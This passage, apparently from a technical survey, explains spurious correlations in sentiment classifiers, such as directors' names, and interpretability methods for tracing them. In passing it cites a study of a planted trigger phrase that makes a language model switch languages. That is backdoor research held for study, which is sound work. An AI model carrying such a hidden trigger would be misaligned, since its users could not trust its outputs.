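$$\mathrm{PN}=p\big(Y(X_i\neq x_i)\neq y \;\big|\; X_i=x_i,\;X_{-i}=x_{-i},\;Y=y\big).$$

Here $X_{-i}$ is the rest of the text, and $Y(\cdot)$ is the label that the text would have after the change. The probability of sufficiency starts from a text without the word and with a different label, and gives the chance that putting the word in would produce $y$:

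$$\mathrm{PS}=p\big(Y(X_i=x_i)=y \;\big|\; X_i\neq x_i,\;X_{-i}=x_{-i},\;Y\neq y\big).$$

The sentence "The film is not good" is negative. If "not" could only be replaced by "very", "really", "quite", "also" or "never", all equally likely, four of the five replacements would make the sentence positive, so "not" would have a probability of necessity (PN) of 0.8 here. In "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", replacing "Spielberg" with any other director's name leaves the sentence positive, so the PN of "Spielberg" is zero. Its probability of sufficiency (PS) is also zero, because adding his name to a complaint doesn't turn it into praise.

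"Brilliant" has a high probability of sufficiency (PS) for the positive label. Replacing "dull" with "brilliant" in "The film is dull" makes the sentence positive. But replacing "good" with "brilliant" in "Nobody could call this film good" leaves it negative, so the word's average PS over all contexts is below 1. "Not" has a lower PS for the negative label. It can turn "very good" into "not good", but in a long positive review it usually negates one phrase without changing the overall sentiment.

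Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a word as $1-\mathrm{PS}$. Strictly, that makes nearly every word spurious, since some context can defeat almost any of them. They admit this and suggest accepting words with a high PS in practice. "Brilliant" is then acceptable, while "not" and "Spielberg" are both spurious but call for opposite treatment. A classifier should ignore the name, because its PN is low, but it has to use "not" together with the words around it. (Their experiments on sentence pairs agree: erasing an irrelevant feature from a model cost little accuracy, and erasing a necessary one cost a lot.)

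The drawback is that both probabilities concern texts nobody wrote. A language model can generate replacement words, but a person has to read and label the altered texts. The result also depends on the replacements, so "brilliant" looks much less necessary if the model usually replaces it with "wonderful".

### Changing the director and keeping the opinion

PN and PS describe what happens to the true label. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, state instead what should happen to the prediction. Let $Z$ be something that ought not to matter, such as who directed the film, and let $X(z)$ be the review as it would have read if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

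$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all } z,z'.$$

$Z$ is a fact about the film rather than a word, so it can affect a review in several places, such as the titles of the director's earlier films. The invented classifier that gave a positive label to the complaint about the long Spielberg film is not invariant, because replacing the director's name with one that has no weight changes its output to negative. Using "not" and "brilliant" doesn't violate invariance, since neither word depends on the director.

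This gives the intuitive answer for all three words, but only because somebody chose the director as $Z$. In one experiment on sentence pairs, Veitch and colleagues chose negation words as $Z$, which makes "not" the feature to ignore. They call the choice a "problem-specific judgement" and say that even using a film's genre to predict sentiment may or may not be reasonable.

Nobody can observe the same review written about another director's film. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that an invariant classifier must meet on ordinary data, and these depend on what causes what. If the reviewer's opinion causes the text, the prediction must be independent of $Z$ among reviews with the same label:

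$$f(X)\perp Z\mid Y .$$

If the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and a common cause links $Z$ to the label, the prediction must be independent of $Z$ overall:

$$f(X)\perp Z .$$

Suppose 16 of 20 reviews of Spielberg's films are positive, and 8 of 20 reviews of another director's films are positive. A classifier that labels every review correctly outputs "positive" for 80 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second. It meets the first condition because it treats reviews with the same label alike, whichever director they concern. It violates the second condition, which requires the same share of positive outputs for both groups. To meet that condition, it would have to mislabel at least 8 of the 40 reviews.

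For training, this means adding a term to the loss that penalizes differences between the distributions of predictions, either within each label or overall. The penalty has to match the causal structure. In one of Veitch and colleagues' tests on Amazon reviews, where the label influenced the text, the overall penalty made the classifier more sensitive to irrelevant changes. Even with the right penalty, a classifier can meet the condition on average and still react to names in individual reviews.

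Movie ratings probably belong to the first case. Veitch and colleagues put them there, and *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) classifies sentiment in reviews the same way. But Lyu and Jin (2023), in *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*, describe two other possibilities. A reviewer may write down the pros and cons before settling on a rating, or an annotator may infer the rating from the text. *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?* (2024) notes that for established collections of Yelp, Amazon and app reviews, researchers cannot ask the writers which process they followed. The choice of penalty therefore depends on an assumption that is plausible but hard to check.

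If the opinion causes the text, the invariant classifier that does best on the training data is also the best invariant classifier on data where the link between director and opinion is different, for example because different directors' films now get good reviews. This requires the causal relations and the overall share of positive reviews to stay the same. An invariant classifier may not be the best classifier overall, because it may have to discard useful text that depends on both the director and the opinion.

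Veitch and colleagues allow the link between $Z$ and the label to arise in two ways. The first is a common cause, as when fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings to all films than horror fans do. The second is selection. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many, horror films will look better than they are. In their experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues add a third mechanism, in which the label generates the spurious feature. They treat actors' names separately as "semantically loaded" shortcuts, since a language model may associate something with a name before it is trained on any labelled reviews.

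### A director's record as evidence

None of these mechanisms quite fits Spielberg, because directors help to make films good or bad. Replacing the word "Spielberg" in a finished review does not change the reviewer's opinion, so the word has no effect on the label. But it is evidence of who directed the film, and a different director would have made a different film, which the reviewer might have judged differently.

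A correlation can therefore be spurious in the statistical sense and still be useful. In Bell and Wang's example, the phase of the moon affects both the brightness of the night and the tides, so a model could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness, even though moonlight doesn't move the sea. A director's name can help a classifier predict a review's sentiment in the same way, so there should be a reason for discarding that information.

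Bayes' rule gives the value of that information:

$$\frac{P(\text{positive}\mid\text{text, director})}{P(\text{negative}\mid\text{text, director})}
=\frac{P(\text{positive}\mid\text{director})}{P(\text{negative}\mid\text{director})}\times
\frac{P(\text{text}\mid\text{positive, director})}{P(\text{text}\mid\text{negative, director})}.$$

If 80 percent of a director's reviews are positive, the name alone gives odds of 4 to 1 that a review is positive. A clear complaint can outweigh that record. If the text is twenty times as likely in a negative review as in a positive one, the chance that the review is positive falls to about 17 percent. If the text is equally likely in positive and negative reviews, the chance stays at 80 percent. On such reviews, a forecaster who uses the record is right 80 percent of the time, while one who ignores it can only guess.

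Schwartz and Stanovsky defend this kind of guess as part of understanding language. Writers leave out what they expect readers to know, so readers fall back on what is usually true, for example that people are happy when they receive a gift. Balancing a dataset to remove every such pattern would prevent a model from learning them. *Spawrious* (2023), an image benchmark, also accepts that people use context. It treats a spurious feature as harmful if the feature is enough to trigger a prediction when the object itself is absent. By that standard, a classifier may use a director's name as supporting evidence, but the name alone should not lead it to predict a sentiment that the review doesn't express.

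A director's record helps forecast whether a critic liked a film, but it can distort a measurement of what the reviews themselves express, which is what people normally use a sentiment classifier for. Suppose a new Spielberg film has 100 reviews, of which 30 clearly praise it, 30 clearly criticise it and 40 are hard to read. A classifier that falls back on Spielberg's record labels all 40 positive and reports 70 percent approval. It has counted his record 40 times, as if each were a new opinion. Anyone who wants to combine the record with the reviews can do so once, after the reviews are classified. The classifier also errs most when a film falls short of the director's usual standard, which is when the reviews would be most informative.

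Fallback knowledge also goes out of date. One of Schwartz and Stanovsky's examples, from 2022, was that Joe Biden is the president of the United States. They knew that such facts expire, but a trained classifier keeps the old fact until someone retrains it.

This reply also has a weakness. Pang and Lee's snippets inherit their labels from whole reviews, so a classifier can only guess the label of a snippet that expresses no opinion, and a correct guess based on the director's name raises its benchmark score. Schwartz and Stanovsky tested a similar case on a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank: "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." A delighted or a disappointed viewer could have written this, but the model labeled it positive with 99.99 percent confidence. Three methods for explaining predictions all ranked "great" or "surprise"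 among the three most influential words.

Some people would prefer a model that abstains or asks for more context when it is unsure. This would settle most of the dispute about names, because a classifier could report that the text is unclear and leave a forecaster to consider the director's record. Datasets with only two labels don't allow this answer. But as long as the task is to report the opinion in the text, it is fair to call the correlation between the director's name and the label spurious.

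### Names that carry an opinion

Ignoring every name would go too far. Joshi and colleagues mention a difficult case in a footnote: "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic." Replacing "Titanic" with a notorious flop turns the sentence from praise into criticism, so the name has a high PN here. Elsewhere in the paper, they put both the PN and the PS of "Titanic" at zero, which can only be an approximation. If one mention in fifty is a comparison like this, and half of the possible replacements would flip its label, the average PN is 0.01, which is close to zero even though the name decides the label in a few sentences.

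A reader also can't find the opinion in that sentence without knowing what people think of *Titanic*, so reading the text sometimes requires outside knowledge about films. Whether the correlation is spurious depends on why the reviewer used the name. In "Spielberg's new film", the name identifies the director of the film under review, while in the comparison the reviewer chose the name to express a verdict. In Veitch and colleagues' terms, the first name comes from $Z$ and the second from the opinion $Y$. Changing the director of the reviewed film would leave the comparison in place, so an invariant classifier may use it.

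Reviewers can use a director's good reputation to praise or criticize someone else's film, as in "worthy of Spielberg" or "no match for Spielberg." Single-word counts combine these mentions of Spielberg with those in reviews of his own films, but a transformer could in principle learn to use the comparison and ignore the directing credit.

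## How a transformer turns a name into a prediction

Researchers can test whether a name affects a transformer's predictions by changing the name and comparing the outputs. To find out how the name affects them, they also have to change numbers inside the network. Eshuijs and colleagues did both with GPT-2, using actors' names and controlling how those names were linked to the label.

### Planting actors' names in IMDb reviews

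The ActorCorr dataset consists of edited reviews from the IMDb collection of Maas and colleagues. A small share of its 24,862 training reviews contain the name of one of two chosen actors. The "good" actor appears in positive reviews and the "bad" actor in negative ones, so the terms refer only to the reviews' labels, not the actors' talent.

The name-swap test uses three versions of each test review: one with neither planted name, one with the good actor and one with the bad actor. The opinion stays the same across the versions, so any change in the prediction comes from the name. Natural reviews rarely allow such a clean comparison, because a review of a Spielberg film also mentions his titles, his regular actors and his usual subjects, and a classifier may have learned something about each.

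The paper gives the default frequency of the names in the training data as both 0.03 percent and 72 reviews, which don't match. Seventy-two out of 24,862 reviews is 0.29 percent, while 0.03 percent would be only seven reviews, so the intended figure is almost certainly 0.3 percent. The difference matters because it changes how little evidence a model appears to need to learn a shortcut. A well-known actor or director could realistically be mentioned 72 times in a collection this size, and it would be much more alarming if seven mentions were enough.

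### How far the names changed the predictions

A misleading name had a large effect on the fine-tuned model:

| Test reviews | Accuracy with neither planted name | Accuracy with the misleading name | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 54.3% (bad actor) | 29.8 |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% (good actor) | 36.5 |

With the good actor's name in the text, the model labelled two thirds of the negative reviews positive, which is worse than guessing.

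Eshuijs and colleagues summarise such results in one number, which they abbreviate to ACAC. It is the average of the two drops:

$$\mathrm{ACAC}=\tfrac12\Big[\big(\mathrm{Acc}_{+}-\mathrm{Acc}_{+}^{\text{bad}}\big)+\big(\mathrm{Acc}_{-}-\mathrm{Acc}_{-}^{\text{good}}\big)\Big].$$

The subscripts stand for positive and negative reviews, and the superscripts for the planted name. The average drop in the table is about 33 points. This average covers only cases where the name points to the wrong label, so gains on reviews where the name helps cannot offset the losses.

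The drop also applies only to reviews that contain one of the names. If 0.3 percent of reviews in an ordinary test set mentioned the actor, and all of them were misleading, a 33-point drop on those reviews would lower overall accuracy by a tenth of a point, which is too small to notice in a benchmark score.

The model was not a strong classifier even without the planted names. Its accuracy was 77 percent, assuming positive and negative reviews are equally common. The linear classifier of Maas and colleagues reached about 88 percent on the original IMDb test set, though the comparison is rough because the test sets differ. A name can more easily decide the label when the model is unsure about the opinion in a review, so a better classifier might have lost less accuracy.

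How often the name appeared and how consistently it was linked to one label both mattered. Eshuijs and colleagues tested four pairs of names at frequencies of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 percent, or about 25, 75 and 249 reviews. At the lowest frequency, only two of the pairs produced a clear drop on negative reviews. About 25 mentions therefore seems to be near the lower limit for this model to learn a shortcut, and whether it learns one at that frequency depends on the names. A name with 25 mentions, all in positive reviews, has a $z$ of 5 in the test by Gardner and colleagues, just above their threshold of about 4.96. Training doesn't use that threshold, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

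They measured consistency as purity, the share of a name's reviews that have the expected label. They tested names with 80 percent purity as well as perfectly consistent ones. At 80 percent purity, a name with 72 mentions would have about 58 reviews that fit the pattern and 14 that contradict it. In a linear classifier, such exceptions keep the name's weight finite. Even popular directors get some bad reviews, so results for perfectly consistent names probably overstate the effect of a natural name.

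### Measuring the effect of one component

The accuracy figures show that GPT-2 uses the names, but not which of its parts are responsible. To trace the effect, Eshuijs and colleagues needed a finer measure than right or wrong. They used the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's scores (logits) for its two answers, "B" for positive and "A" for negative:

$$\mathrm{LD}=\mathrm{logit}(\text{B})-\mathrm{logit}(\text{A}).$$

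A logit difference above zero means that the model gives "positive" a higher probability than "negative". If only these two answers are possible, the logistic function turns the difference into the probability of a positive label, as it does with the score of a linear classifier.

When an invented complaint about a film contains an unfamiliar actor's name, the logit difference is −1.0, which gives a 27 percent probability of a positive label. Replacing that name with the good actor's raises the logit difference to +1.0 and the probability to 73 percent. The question is which components produced this shift of 2.0 in the logit difference.

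Activation patching is the standard way to find out which components carry a feature's effect on the prediction. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes it as three runs of the model. In the first run, the researcher uses the input of interest and stores every component's output. The second run uses an altered input without the important feature. The third repeats the second, but with one component's output replaced by its stored value from the first run. If the prediction moves back towards that of the first run, the component carries some of the effect.

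In the example, the first run has the good actor's name and the second has the unfamiliar one. Suppose that replacing the output of a single attention head in the third run raises the logit difference from −1.0 to −0.2. The head then restores

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{unfamiliar}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{good}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{unfamiliar}}}=\frac{-0.2-(-1.0)}{1.0-(-1.0)}=40\text{ percent}$$

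of the name's effect.

This doesn't show whether the head changes the scores directly or through another head, since later components also receive its output. Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching, which separates the two. The researcher picks a sender and a receiver and passes the sender's changed output only to that receiver, while the other components keep the values they had with the unfamiliar name. If the prediction still changes, the connection between those two components matters.

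Researchers usually work backwards from the output. They first look for components that directly change the logit difference, then for the components that supply those with information. The result is a circuit, a small set of components and connections that produces a particular behaviour.

Patching can mislead, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, explains. A value copied from one run may not fit the context of the other, and if several circuits do the same job, changing one may have little effect. The book recommends combining patching with other evidence. Researchers should check that switching off the components destroys the behaviour, that the effect carries over to new examples, and that patching unrelated components does nothing. Swapping one actor's name for another is a favourable case because the two runs differ in only a few tokens.

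### The route from the name to the label

The circuit that Eshuijs and colleagues found has two main stages. The first multi-layer perceptron, near the bottom of the network, processes the tokens of the actor's name and adds information to the vector at that position for later components to use. Much higher up, a few attention heads copy this information to the last position, where it shifts the scores towards "A" or "B". The most important is head 11.2, the third head in the twelfth and last layer (both numbers start from zero).

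The circuit treats the planted names much as a linear classifier treats words. The perceptron helps the network recognise the name, and the heads add a positive or negative amount to the logit difference. Unlike a linear classifier, a head can vary this amount with the context, because its attention to the name depends on the vectors at both the name's position and the position attending to it.

Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that these heads push the model towards a label before it has processed the complete input, which they call a premature decision. The decision is premature in the sense that the information head 11.2 copies lacks later context. The head itself is in the last layer, where most of the computation is already over. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the vector at each position can contain information only about that token and the ones before it. If a review opens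 with an actor's name and then calls the film dull, the vector at the name can't contain any information about "dull". That information reaches the last position by other routes, where it can counteract the name's effect on the prediction.

In the two cases for which Eshuijs and colleagues report a figure, the circuit restored 57 and 69 percent of the name's effect. In the invented complaint, the name shifted the logit difference from −1.0 to +1.0. Restoring 57 or 69 percent of that shift would bring the difference to +0.14 or +0.38. Both values are above zero, so the circuit alone would be enough to change the label. But the remaining 31 to 43 percent of the effect travels by other routes, so a list of the main heads only partly explains the shortcut.

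### Tracing a head's output back to words

The important heads can also help to find shortcuts that nobody planted. A head produces its output at the last position by adding up vectors from all the positions in the text, each multiplied by an attention weight. That makes it possible to calculate how much each token contributes to the label through that head. Eshuijs and colleagues turned this idea into a method called Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). Leaving out the network's normalisation steps, the contribution of token $i$ through head $h$ is

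$$c_i^h = a_i^h\,\big(o_i^h\cdot(u_B-u_A)\big).$$

Here $a_i^h$ is the attention weight the head gives to token $i$ from the last position, and $o_i^h$ is the vector it would copy from that token. The model uses the vectors $u_A$ and $u_B$ to compute the scores for "A" and "B", so the product in brackets measures how strongly the copied vector favours "B" over "A".

Suppose a head gives the name an attention weight of 0.6, and the vector copied from the name favours "B" by 3, so the name contributes +1.8. The word "dull" gets a weight of 0.05 and its vector favours "A" by 2, so it contributes −0.1. A full stop gets the remaining 0.35, but its vector favours neither answer, so it contributes nothing. Attention weights alone would make the full stop look seven times as important as "dull".

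Eshuijs and colleagues compared HTA with two established methods, LIME and Integrated Gradients. LIME removes random sets of words from a text, records how the prediction changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. Integrated Gradients starts from a neutral input, moves towards the real one in small steps and adds up how sensitive the output is to each token along the way. These methods explain the final prediction, which depends on the name and the genuine words. HTA explains only what the chosen heads contribute, so a name that dominates those heads can stand out even in a review with plenty of genuine words. HTA also needs only one run of the model, while the other two need many.

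Eshuijs and colleagues found HTA effective at detecting the planted names. However, they had located the important heads by using names they already knew to be shortcuts, which gives HTA an advantage that LIME and Integrated Gradients don't have. Someone who is looking for unknown shortcuts in natural reviews must first decide which heads to examine. The late heads that push the label most strongly would be reasonable candidates, but they may respond to "brilliant" as well as to a name, and a person would still have to judge which of the highly ranked words are genuine. (Methods that start from the whole vocabulary leave the same judgment to people.)

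### Switching the heads off

Eshuijs and colleagues tested whether a few heads carry most of the effect by switching those heads off. The average drop from a misleading name shrank from 30 points to 6. Patching had shown that the circuit can produce much of the effect, and this experiment showed that the model largely depends on those heads for it.

Switching off the heads removed 80 percent of the drop in accuracy, although the whole circuit restored only 57 and 69 percent of the name's effect. Both results can hold because a prediction flips only when the logit difference crosses zero. If a name shifts the invented complaint's logit difference from −1.0 to +1.0 and the remaining routes supply 40 percent of that shift, the difference without the heads is −0.2. The label is then correct again, although the name still has some effect.

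The improvement also suggests that the shortcut had not replaced the model's ability to recognise the opinion in a review. If fine-tuning had destroyed that ability, switching off a few heads could not have restored it. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) gives a similar account of a different error in newer models. Openly available language models sometimes complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". But their preference for "bird" is usually weaker than it is without the negation. Some part of the network therefore responds to "cannot", but another mechanism outweighs it. Switching off some attention modules largely restored the preference for the right answer.

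Switching off a head to remove the shortcut can also remove useful evidence, because a head that responds to planted names may also respond to genuine sentiment words. When Eshuijs and colleagues repeated the training, the most important heads differed between runs, though they were always in layers 9 to 11. Anyone who retrains the classifier therefore has to search for the heads again.

### How far the circuit generalises

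Eshuijs and colleagues studied only one kind of shortcut, in GPT-2, a 2019 model that is very small by current standards. The shortcut was a planted actor's name, a short, fixed sequence of tokens that an attention head can pick out easily. A shortcut that depends on a review's style or length isn't located at one place in the text, so a head could not simply copy it from one position to another.

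Other studies have also found heads that respond to a shortcut, but not always at the same depth in the model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* examines an eight-billion-parameter language model with a planted trigger phrase that makes it continue English text in French. In that model, early attention heads detect the trigger, whereas in GPT-2 the heads that copy the actor's name are among the last. The tasks differ as well as the models, since the trigger has to change the language of a whole continuation and the name only one answer.

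*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a shortcut in chest X-ray classifiers. Hospitals often stamp a code in the corner of an X-ray, and a classifier can learn to rely on the code instead of the lungs. The study traces this to one attention head in layer 8, which consistently attends to the stamped text across two datasets and three network designs. This supports the idea that individual heads can specialise in a shortcut, but it is weaker evidence about directors' names, because a stamp always sits near the edge of the picture and a name can appear anywhere in a review.

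The planted names also differ from natural ones because Eshuijs and colleagues linked each name to a label by choosing the reviews in which it appeared. In natural reviews, the other words may predict the label well enough that a name has little influence. ActorCorr keeps those words and the model still learned the names, but 72 perfectly consistent reviews are stronger evidence than most natural names provide.

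### How "Spielberg" moves among words of praise

In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They compared the words whose vectors were closest to that of "spielberg" before and after fine-tuning. SST2 uses Pang and Lee's movie-review snippets, so the name was already in the reviews, not inserted for the study.

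Chew and colleagues got a vector for each word by feeding the word to the model on its own, with only the markers for the beginning and end of a text, and averaging the outputs of the last layer. They did the same for all 50,265 tokens in RoBERTa's vocabulary, then ranked the tokens by their cosine similarity to the word. Cosine similarity is high when two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

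Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of "spielberg" included "spiegel", "rosenberg", "goldberg", "zimmerman" and "iceberg". These are mostly surnames or words with a similar spelling, and none has much to do with film. After fine-tuning, the neighbours included "exquisite", "remarkable", "dedicated", "important" and "lasting", which mostly express approval.

In the training data, 92 percent of the examples that contain "spielberg" are positive, but these examples may come from fewer independent opinions than it seems. SST2 has 67,300 training examples, far more than the 10,662 snippets, because many examples are phrases cut from a longer sentence. One favourable sentence about Spielberg can therefore produce several positive examples, which affect training in much the same way as more reviews would.

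Chew and colleagues argue that this movement gives a spurious word its influence, because the classifier can no longer distinguish the word from genuine ones once its vector lies among theirs. The evidence that the movement comes first is limited. The vectors come from the last layer of the fine-tuned model, just before the part that outputs the label, where any word the model treats as positive is likely to end up near other positive words. The new neighbours therefore show that the model associates "spielberg" with praise, but not whether the movement causes the shortcut or only reflects it. They are also weak evidence of how the model handles full reviews, because it processed the name without any context.

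To turn the movement into a number, Chew and colleagues define a spurious score. It takes the 100 nearest neighbours of a word before fine-tuning and the 100 nearest after it, and compares how positive a reference model $f^*$ considers them:

$$\text{score}=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big|f^*(\mathcal N_i^{\theta_0})-f^*(\mathcal N_i^{\theta})\big|,\qquad K=100.$$

Here $\mathcal N_i^{\theta_0}$ is the $i$-th neighbour in the original model and $\mathcal N_i^{\theta}$ is the $i$-th neighbour in the fine-tuned one. If the reference model gives every old neighbour a 50 percent probability of being positive and every new one 95 percent, the score is 45 percentage points. A word such as "brilliant" should score low, because its neighbours were probably words of praise before fine-tuning.

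They first tried the score on shortcuts planted in Amazon product reviews. They filtered the training data, rather than inserting words, so that every review with "book" was positive and every review with "movie" was negative. In the selection model of Gardner and colleagues, this discards all the contradicting examples. After fine-tuning, "movie" had a score of 67.4 with the filtered data and 0.09 with the unfiltered data. The score for "film", which they had not filtered, stayed at 0.03, so the model had not extended what it learned about "movie" to a near-synonym. The words also moved when 80 or 90 percent of the reviews fitted the pattern, but less clearly.

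The score is less reliable in natural data. Chew and colleagues ranked the tokens in SST2 by score and asked three people whether each top-ranked word was causally related to the sentiment. By majority vote, they judged 60 percent of the top 10 words spurious, 50 percent of the top 20 and 53 percent of the top 50. An earlier method that needs several datasets reached 40, 35 and 32 percent. Chew and colleagues had no unbiased data for a reference model, so they used a model fine-tuned on the same possibly biased reviews, which may account for some of the errors.

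"Spielberg" is not among the eight top-ranked spurious words that Chew and colleagues list for SST2. The list does include "not", which a sentiment classifier needs, and "void", "default" and "bottom", which could easily appear in a complaint. They chose to examine "spielberg" because earlier work had already identified it, so their analysis helps to explain a known case but is not evidence that they would have found it using the score. In a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, the score did rank a proper name first. It was "Canada", and 94 percent of the comments that contained it were toxic.

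### Keeping words near their original meaning

If fine-tuning moves words to the wrong place, limiting the movement should weaken the shortcut. Chew and colleagues call their family of fixes NFL, short for "doN't Forget your Language", and tested four versions. The simplest freezes the pre-trained model and trains only a small classifier on top of it. Another lets the whole model change but adds a penalty when the output vector for a token moves away from its original direction:

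$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{cos-dist}\big(\mathcal M_\theta(w_m),\,\mathcal M_{\theta_0}(w_m)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal M_{\theta_0}$ is the original model, $\mathcal M_\theta$ the model in training and $w_m$ the $m$-th token of the text. The third version penalises changes to the model's parameters:

$$\sum_i(\theta^i-\theta_0^i)^2.$$

This resembles the L2 penalty for logistic regression, except that it pulls each parameter towards its pre-trained value rather than towards zero. The fourth version, prompt-tuning, freezes the model's own parameters and trains a classifier and a set of extra vectors that act like additional input.

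For the Amazon reviews, Chew and colleagues measured accuracy on test data filtered in the same way as the training data, and on unfiltered reviews that contained at least one of the planted words:

| Training method | Filtered test reviews | Unfiltered reviews with a planted word |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% |
| Frozen model | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| Penalty on outputs | 92.9% | 85.7% |
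| Penalty on parameters | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Prompt-tuning | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on unfiltered data | 94.8% | 95.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning did little better than guessing on the unfiltered reviews. Prompt-tuning scored within three points of a model trained on unfiltered data, but lost 1.5 points on the filtered test. In the toxicity data, where "people" was the planted word, the penalty on parameters raised accuracy on the corresponding test from 50.3 to 80.9 percent. With the same penalty, pre-trained models that started with better representations had a smaller remaining gap.

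The fixes work on these planted shortcuts, but the table is evidence against the explanation behind them, because less movement in the word vectors did not reliably mean less dependence on the shortcut. The vectors in a frozen model cannot move, so its spurious score is zero by construction. Yet it did worst of the four fixes, because the small classifier on top can still learn to use "movie" as evidence wherever the original vectors make the word recognisable. The penalty on parameters left "movie" with a score of 4.83, more than twice the 2.28 under the penalty on outputs, but still gave higher accuracy.

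Chew and colleagues tested the fixes only on planted correlations, so they did not measure whether NFL improves predictions for reviews that mention Spielberg. They also acknowledge that NFL relies on the pre-trained model being free of the bias. That assumption looks reasonable for "spielberg" in RoBERTa, because the word's original neighbours were other surnames. But *How Language Models Process Negation* traces the bias from its shortcut modules back to pre-training. If a model already associates Spielberg with acclaimed films before it sees a labelled review, NFL would preserve that association by keeping the model close to its starting point.

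## What happens to accuracy when the correlation changes

A shortcut based on a director's name costs little accuracy while most reviews that mention the name fit the pattern. It costs much more when they stop fitting it. Among the reviews that mention one director, let $r$ be the share in the majority group, where the name points to the right label. Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy on that group and $b$ its accuracy on the minority group. Accuracy on all the reviews with the name is then

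$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{name}}=r\,a+(1-r)\,b .$$

With invented values of $a=0.95$ and $b=0.60$, accuracy is 88 percent when 80 percent of the director's reviews are positive ($r=0.8$). If the next few films flop and only 20 percent of the reviews are positive, $r$ falls to 0.2 and accuracy to 67 percent. The classifier and its accuracy within each group haven't changed, so its worst-group accuracy is 60 percent in both cases.

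### Why an ordinary test misses the fault

If the name occurs in 0.5 percent of reviews, this 21-point fall lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.1 points. In a test set of 25,000 reviews, the size of the one built by Maas and colleagues, 125 would mention the director, and the classifier would misclassify about 26 more of them. For a classifier that is right 90 percent of the time, accuracy on a test set this size varies by about 0.2 points by chance alone.

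A classifier that uses the shortcut can even score higher on an ordinary test than one that doesn't. Suppose a second classifier ignores the name and gets 85 percent in both groups. On these reviews, it scores three points lower than the first classifier at $r=0.8$ and 18 points higher at $r=0.2$. The two score the same when $r$ is about 0.71. Anyone who picks the classifier with the better in-distribution score will therefore pick the one that uses the name.

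The figure of 0.1 points also depends on the reviews covering a broad mix of films. A studio that runs the classifier only on reviews of its new release may find the director's name in 40 percent of them, and the same fall in $r$ would then lower accuracy by 8.4 points.

Grunenwald and colleagues measured $a$ and $b$ for planted names. Using the ActorCorr design of Eshuijs and colleagues, they inserted Morgan Freeman (mostly into positive reviews) and Adam Sandler (mostly into negative ones) into 5 percent of their IMDb training data, then trained a linear classifier on the vectors of a frozen language model. Accuracy was 87.0 percent when the name's usual label matched the review's and 57.4 percent when it did not. With these values, the formula gives 81 percent at $r=0.8$ and 63 percent at $r=0.2$. Yet the pooled score on their out-of-distribution test was 73.9 percent, 1.6 points below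 the in-distribution score.

Ordinary test sets do contain minority reviews, but too few to affect overall accuracy much, so nobody sees the fault unless they score those reviews separately. *CausalSent Interpretable Sentiment Classification with RieszNet* (Frees and Pollack, 2025) gives an IMDb example for the word "love", which usually goes with praise. The reviewer mentions "the girl he loves" while describing the plot, then calls the man an awful actor.

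### How the correlation can change

A run of bad films lowers $r$ directly and can leave everything else about the reviews unchanged. Wang and Culotta imagined this case for Spielberg.

New names do less harm. If a director's first film comes out after training, the classifier usually has no weight for the name and loses only the small advantage that familiar names gave it. The exception is a shared surname, because a classifier that counts single words will apply whatever weight it has for "anderson" to a new director called Anderson.

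Moving a classifier to another review site can change both $r$ and $b$. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) notes that IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes differ in the kind of reviewer and the length of the reviews. If critics and users disagree about a director, $r$ changes. Shorter reviews contain fewer genuine words, so $b$ probably falls too.

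Reviews of other products, such as hotels or kitchen appliances, rarely mention film directors, so directors' names can seldom mislead a classifier there, though other shortcuts may still fail. A drop in accuracy between film reviews and hotel reviews is therefore poor evidence of whether the classifier relies on directors' names.

The cleanest natural test would be a director whose films went from well reviewed to poorly reviewed, or the reverse, but few directors have enough reviews from both before and after such a change. Researchers have instead reversed the correlation by rewriting existing reviews.

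### Reviews rewritten to reverse the opinion

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to turn positive IMDb reviews into negative ones and vice versa. They excluded the longest fifth of the training reviews, sampled 2,500 from the rest and gave each to two workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers had to make the opposite label fit, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. They earned 65 cents per revision, which took about five minutes. Some workers swapped adjectives, some put words in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm, and one changed a rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8.

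After rejecting failed edits, the researchers kept one edited version of each remaining review, which gave 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing. They trained five models, and the table below shows three of them. The support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier on weighted word counts, and the Bi-LSTM is an older kind of neural network that reads a text word by word in both directions. Each cell gives percent accuracy on the original test reviews, then on the edited ones.

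| Training reviews | SVM | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
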